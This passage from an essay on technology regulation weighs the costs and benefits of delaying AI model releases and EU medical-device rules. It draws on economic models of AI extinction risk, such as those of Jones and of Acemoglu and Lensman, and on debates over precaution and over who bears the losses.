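These percentages come from the payoffs in Gans's model. The January 2024 draft's formula for the reversible case has an incorrect plus sign, which would put the limit at 90% instead of 49%. The conclusion still holds after the correction, but the range in which a pessimist should go ahead is much narrower than the draft implies.

Harm from a medical implant can go undetected until many patients have the device, and it can be hard to reverse. The ASR hip's high failure rate became clear only after thousands of patients had received it, and replacing it meant another operation. Clinical trials limit such harm by testing a device on a few hundred people first. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a similar approach for technologies such as AI, where society learns both from time passing and from wider use.

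In their model, a company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however much it discounts those harms. That policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap using the information available at the time, and a company that knows something worrying can go more slowly. They assume that the regulator can observe and cap the scale, which would be hard for an AI model that anyone can download.

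Among policies with this guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would still want to follow later. The EU's fixed deadlines have lacked that property. Lawmakers extended the MDR's transition in 2023 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026. A company that expects another postponement has less reason to prepare.

Waiting can help even if nobody learns anything about the danger, because researchers may find ways to reduce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time. Safety research done during a wait counts as a benefit of waiting only if it would not have happened by that date without the wait.

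### Precaution when the probabilities are unknown

Supporters of the precautionary principle argue that regulators need not estimate a probability before acting. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe the principle as the view that, where serious harm is possible and delay may be irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They note that most experts who warn of this risk say that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely.

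In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because precaution creates risks of its own. A strong version of the principle would forbid a new drug because it may have side effects, and would also forbid keeping the drug from patients, because they may die without it. The principle seems to give an answer only when people consider just one of the two risks. The fetal balloon is a good example, since it can kill a baby but more babies die without it.

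Sunstein nevertheless defends a limited form of precaution. *Maximin* (2020) considers the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks this rule is usually a terrible guide to regulation because it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is and how much people give up to avoid it. In the example above, the worst outcome is zero if the technology is never released and −300 if it is, so maximin would forbid the release even if the chance of harm were one in a million.

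Sunstein accepts that maximin can make sense if regulators cannot assign probabilities at all and the worst case is catastrophic. It is harder to justify when avoiding the worst case is very costly or eliminates very large gains. He adds that some technologies have an unknown chance of extraordinary benefits, just as they have an unknown chance of catastrophe.

A 30-day wait does fairly well by these standards because it costs the average American user about $7 per release. A permanent ban on advanced AI does much worse because it could forgo cures as well as convenience. Whether the probabilities are unknown is also debatable. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who roughly trusts those answers can calculate expected harm and does not need maximin.

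### Economic models of AI risk

Jones's earlier paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares faster economic growth with the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times a year's consumption. Society should keep using AI as long as:

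yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life (in years of consumption) < growth rate

At a 1% risk, the left side is 6%, so using AI is worthwhile. At 2%, it is 12%, and the best choice is to shut AI down immediately. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up". The answer therefore depends on whether the risk is 1% or 2%, and no one can currently distinguish between those levels.

As people become richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, so at a 1% risk they should eventually stop too. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility), the best choice in the model is 40 years of AI growth, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value somewhat faster, the best choice is four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Most of the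 literature favours the faster decline.

Lower mortality raises the acceptable risk more than higher consumption does. In a second version of the model, society chooses once whether to adopt AI and bears the whole risk at that moment. If extra consumption loses value at the faster rate, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption raises this limit only to 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%.

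That case gives a break-even probability without using dollar values. If the fall in the death rate arrives 30 days late, each person's chance of dying rises by about 0.04 percentage points, or about 140,000 deaths in the United States. Judged by deaths alone, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. Counting years of life favours delay somewhat more, because extinction would also kill the young.

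The estimate of 140,000 lives is far higher than the consumer estimate, which is equivalent to 80 lives, because surveys of chatbot users do not capture cures that nobody has discovered. It is also a high-end estimate, because a 30-day wait before releasing one model would delay medicine by much less than 30 days if scientists could keep working with the previous model. New treatments would still have to go through trials and, for devices, review by notified bodies.

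Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings no medical gains, because extinction destroys a longer future. If AI does bring medical gains, the added weight raises the acceptable risk to about 90%, because every future generation also lives longer. Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until it becomes safer. A forum post that extends the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code and reported that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

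Acemoglu and Lensman study how fast to adopt AI instead of whether to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that a disaster may or may not be coming, and that each quiet year makes it less likely. If it comes, some parts of the economy cannot go back to the old technology. A sector should switch to the new technology only when:

gain this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance that the sector cannot switch back × lasting loss

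Their example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage is one to five times what they produce with it. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table shows the best share of sectors using the new technology, recalculated from the published formula.

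| Years after introduction | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly after the first decades. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

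Real adoption has been much faster than the slow schedule in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the slow schedule depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger simply because time passes. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they acknowledge that learning through use could justify experiments in a few sectors. How society learns about the danger is the main disagreement between their model and Gans's, and data on how AI harms come to light could help settle it.

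The model also assumes that firms collect the full value of what they produce but pay for only part of the damage, so in the model they always adopt too early. In reality, firms also do not collect much of the benefit, as Romer's bridge illustrates, so they develop too little. A company may therefore release a dangerous AI model too soon and never build a useful one for a small group of patients.

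Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes that vary by sector or, where those are impractical, a ban on the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. They see the AI Act's high-risk categories as similar. Under such a rule, only the users of a few applications forgo benefits, rather than everyone who wants a newer model.

Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during a pandemic with a death rate of about 0.3%. Using a baseline AI risk of 1%, he finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most cases, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. That is about $300 billion a year for the United States, about 75 times the estimated cost to consumers of a 30-day wait for every new model. The exceptions are cases in which the risk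 is low and the spending does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much such spending would reduce the risk, and even a low-cost rule isn't justified if it has no effect.

### Which side do people undercount?

Some critics argue that regulators ignore harms they cannot see. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market education group FEE, contrasts the victims of bad drugs, whom newspapers name, with the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting for good ones. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, similarly argues that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious.

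Both cite Montazerhodjat and Lo's study, which supports them on pancreatic cancer and contradicts them on prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo call criticism of regulators as too strict or too lenient "uninformed and vacuous" if it doesn't specify how much harm the disease does.

Studies that compare firms before and after a rule change provide better support. Rogers found that patents and new firms increased after the FDA relaxed its rules for particular types of device. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% when it seemed the law might extend product liability. No regulator had refused the missing implants, so a list of refusals would not have included them.

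Others argue that industry exaggerates how much regulation slows innovation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the law professor Anu Bradford attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to a fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent.

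Tomić and Dragičević found that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap in research spending, which fits Bradford's account, though their measure of regulation was crude. The causes Bradford identifies long predate the MDR. They can help explain why Europe has few large technology companies, but a shallow capital market does not explain why Balt stopped selling in Europe a balloon that it still sells elsewhere. An industry can also remain competitive while it drops products that matter greatly to a few hundred people, and the environmental studies measured how firms performed without putting a value on products that customers lost.

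Abiri also argues that AI leads are short-lived, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If so, users lose less when a company delays a model, because they soon have good substitutes, but the delay may also prevent less harm, because another company may soon offer the same dangerous ability.

The device record does not settle whether industry forecasts were accurate. In 2022, manufacturers' stated plans implied the loss of about 17% of their devices, and other forecasts went up to 30%. Nobody can check these figures without a list of the devices on sale before the reform. The EU also extended the deadlines, partly because of such warnings, so the conditions that the forecasts assumed never arose. The forecasts could therefore look exaggerated now even if they were right about what would have happened under the original deadlines.

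Individual claims are easier to check, and the results are mixed. The fetal balloon did disappear from general sale in Europe. But the Z-6 heart catheter, which Gewillig had listed as kept out of Europe, had a French distributor, and new suppliers of charcoal cartridges began to replace those that had left.

Forecasts about AI rules have been less accurate so far, though mostly because of timing. The Center for Data Innovation's estimate of 31 billion euros covered five years in which the AI Act's high-risk duties never applied, and it was several times too high even under its own assumptions.

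Industry could make its next warnings testable. If trade associations listed the devices they expected to lose, and did so before the 2027 and 2028 deadlines, anyone could check the list against EUDAMED afterwards. Firms might be reluctant to tell competitors which products they plan to drop, but an independent body could keep the names confidential until the deadline had passed.

### Who bears the losses

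Both camps mostly argue about total benefits and harms, which don't show who loses. Most of the feared loss under the MDR falls on small groups: newborns with heart defects, children too small for ordinary dialysis machines and people with rare diseases. The safety gains go to a much larger group, anyone who might otherwise have received a faulty implant. A rule can therefore prevent more deaths than it causes and still take away some patients' only treatment.

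Monetary totals can make this worse. In the round-number estimate, a 30-day delay to an AI model costs about $7 per American user, or $0.8 billion in total. At $10 million a life, that equals the deaths of 80 babies, the number who would die if 320 severe cases went without the fetal balloon. Many people would not consider the two losses equal, even though their dollar values are, since hardly any of the AI users would notice theirs.

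Values based on what people would pay or accept also depend on how much money they have. In the AI survey, about 12% of users accounted for nearly half of the total value, partly because AI is more useful to them and perhaps also because they have higher incomes. A rule that protected only the largest total value would favour the heaviest and richest users.

A related weakness of the $10 million figure is that it comes from decisions about small risks. Jones uses it to calculate that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. The same arithmetic gives $1 million for a 10% risk, which is nearly 12 times the average yearly output per person and more than most people could pay. Totals for very large risks are therefore extrapolations.

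Dollar totals are most useful when the losses are small, spread widely and similar in kind, as with a short delay to a consumer chatbot. They mislead when one side of the comparison consists of deaths in a small group, or when the harm is so large that it outweighs everything else in the total. In those cases it is better to report the deaths, the size of the group and the money separately.

Catastrophic AI harm would fall on everyone, including people in poor countries who had no say in a model's release and may never have used it. This counts in favour of caution, but the poor may also have the most to gain. Jones points out that people with low incomes should be more willing to gamble on much higher living standards, while the rich have more to lose. Seriously ill people may also be more willing to take the risk, since they may not live through even a few months' delay to a cure. But neither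 group can accept the risk on behalf of others, and releasing a model would expose others too.

Governments can often make a safety rule less unfair while keeping it. The EU could pay for studies of orphan devices or replace 27 national exemption procedures with one. Either would help the patients who lose most without changing the evidence requirements for other devices. While an AI model's release is delayed, hospitals and security teams could get supervised early access. Compensating the victims of a catastrophe might be impossible, because there might be no one left to do it.
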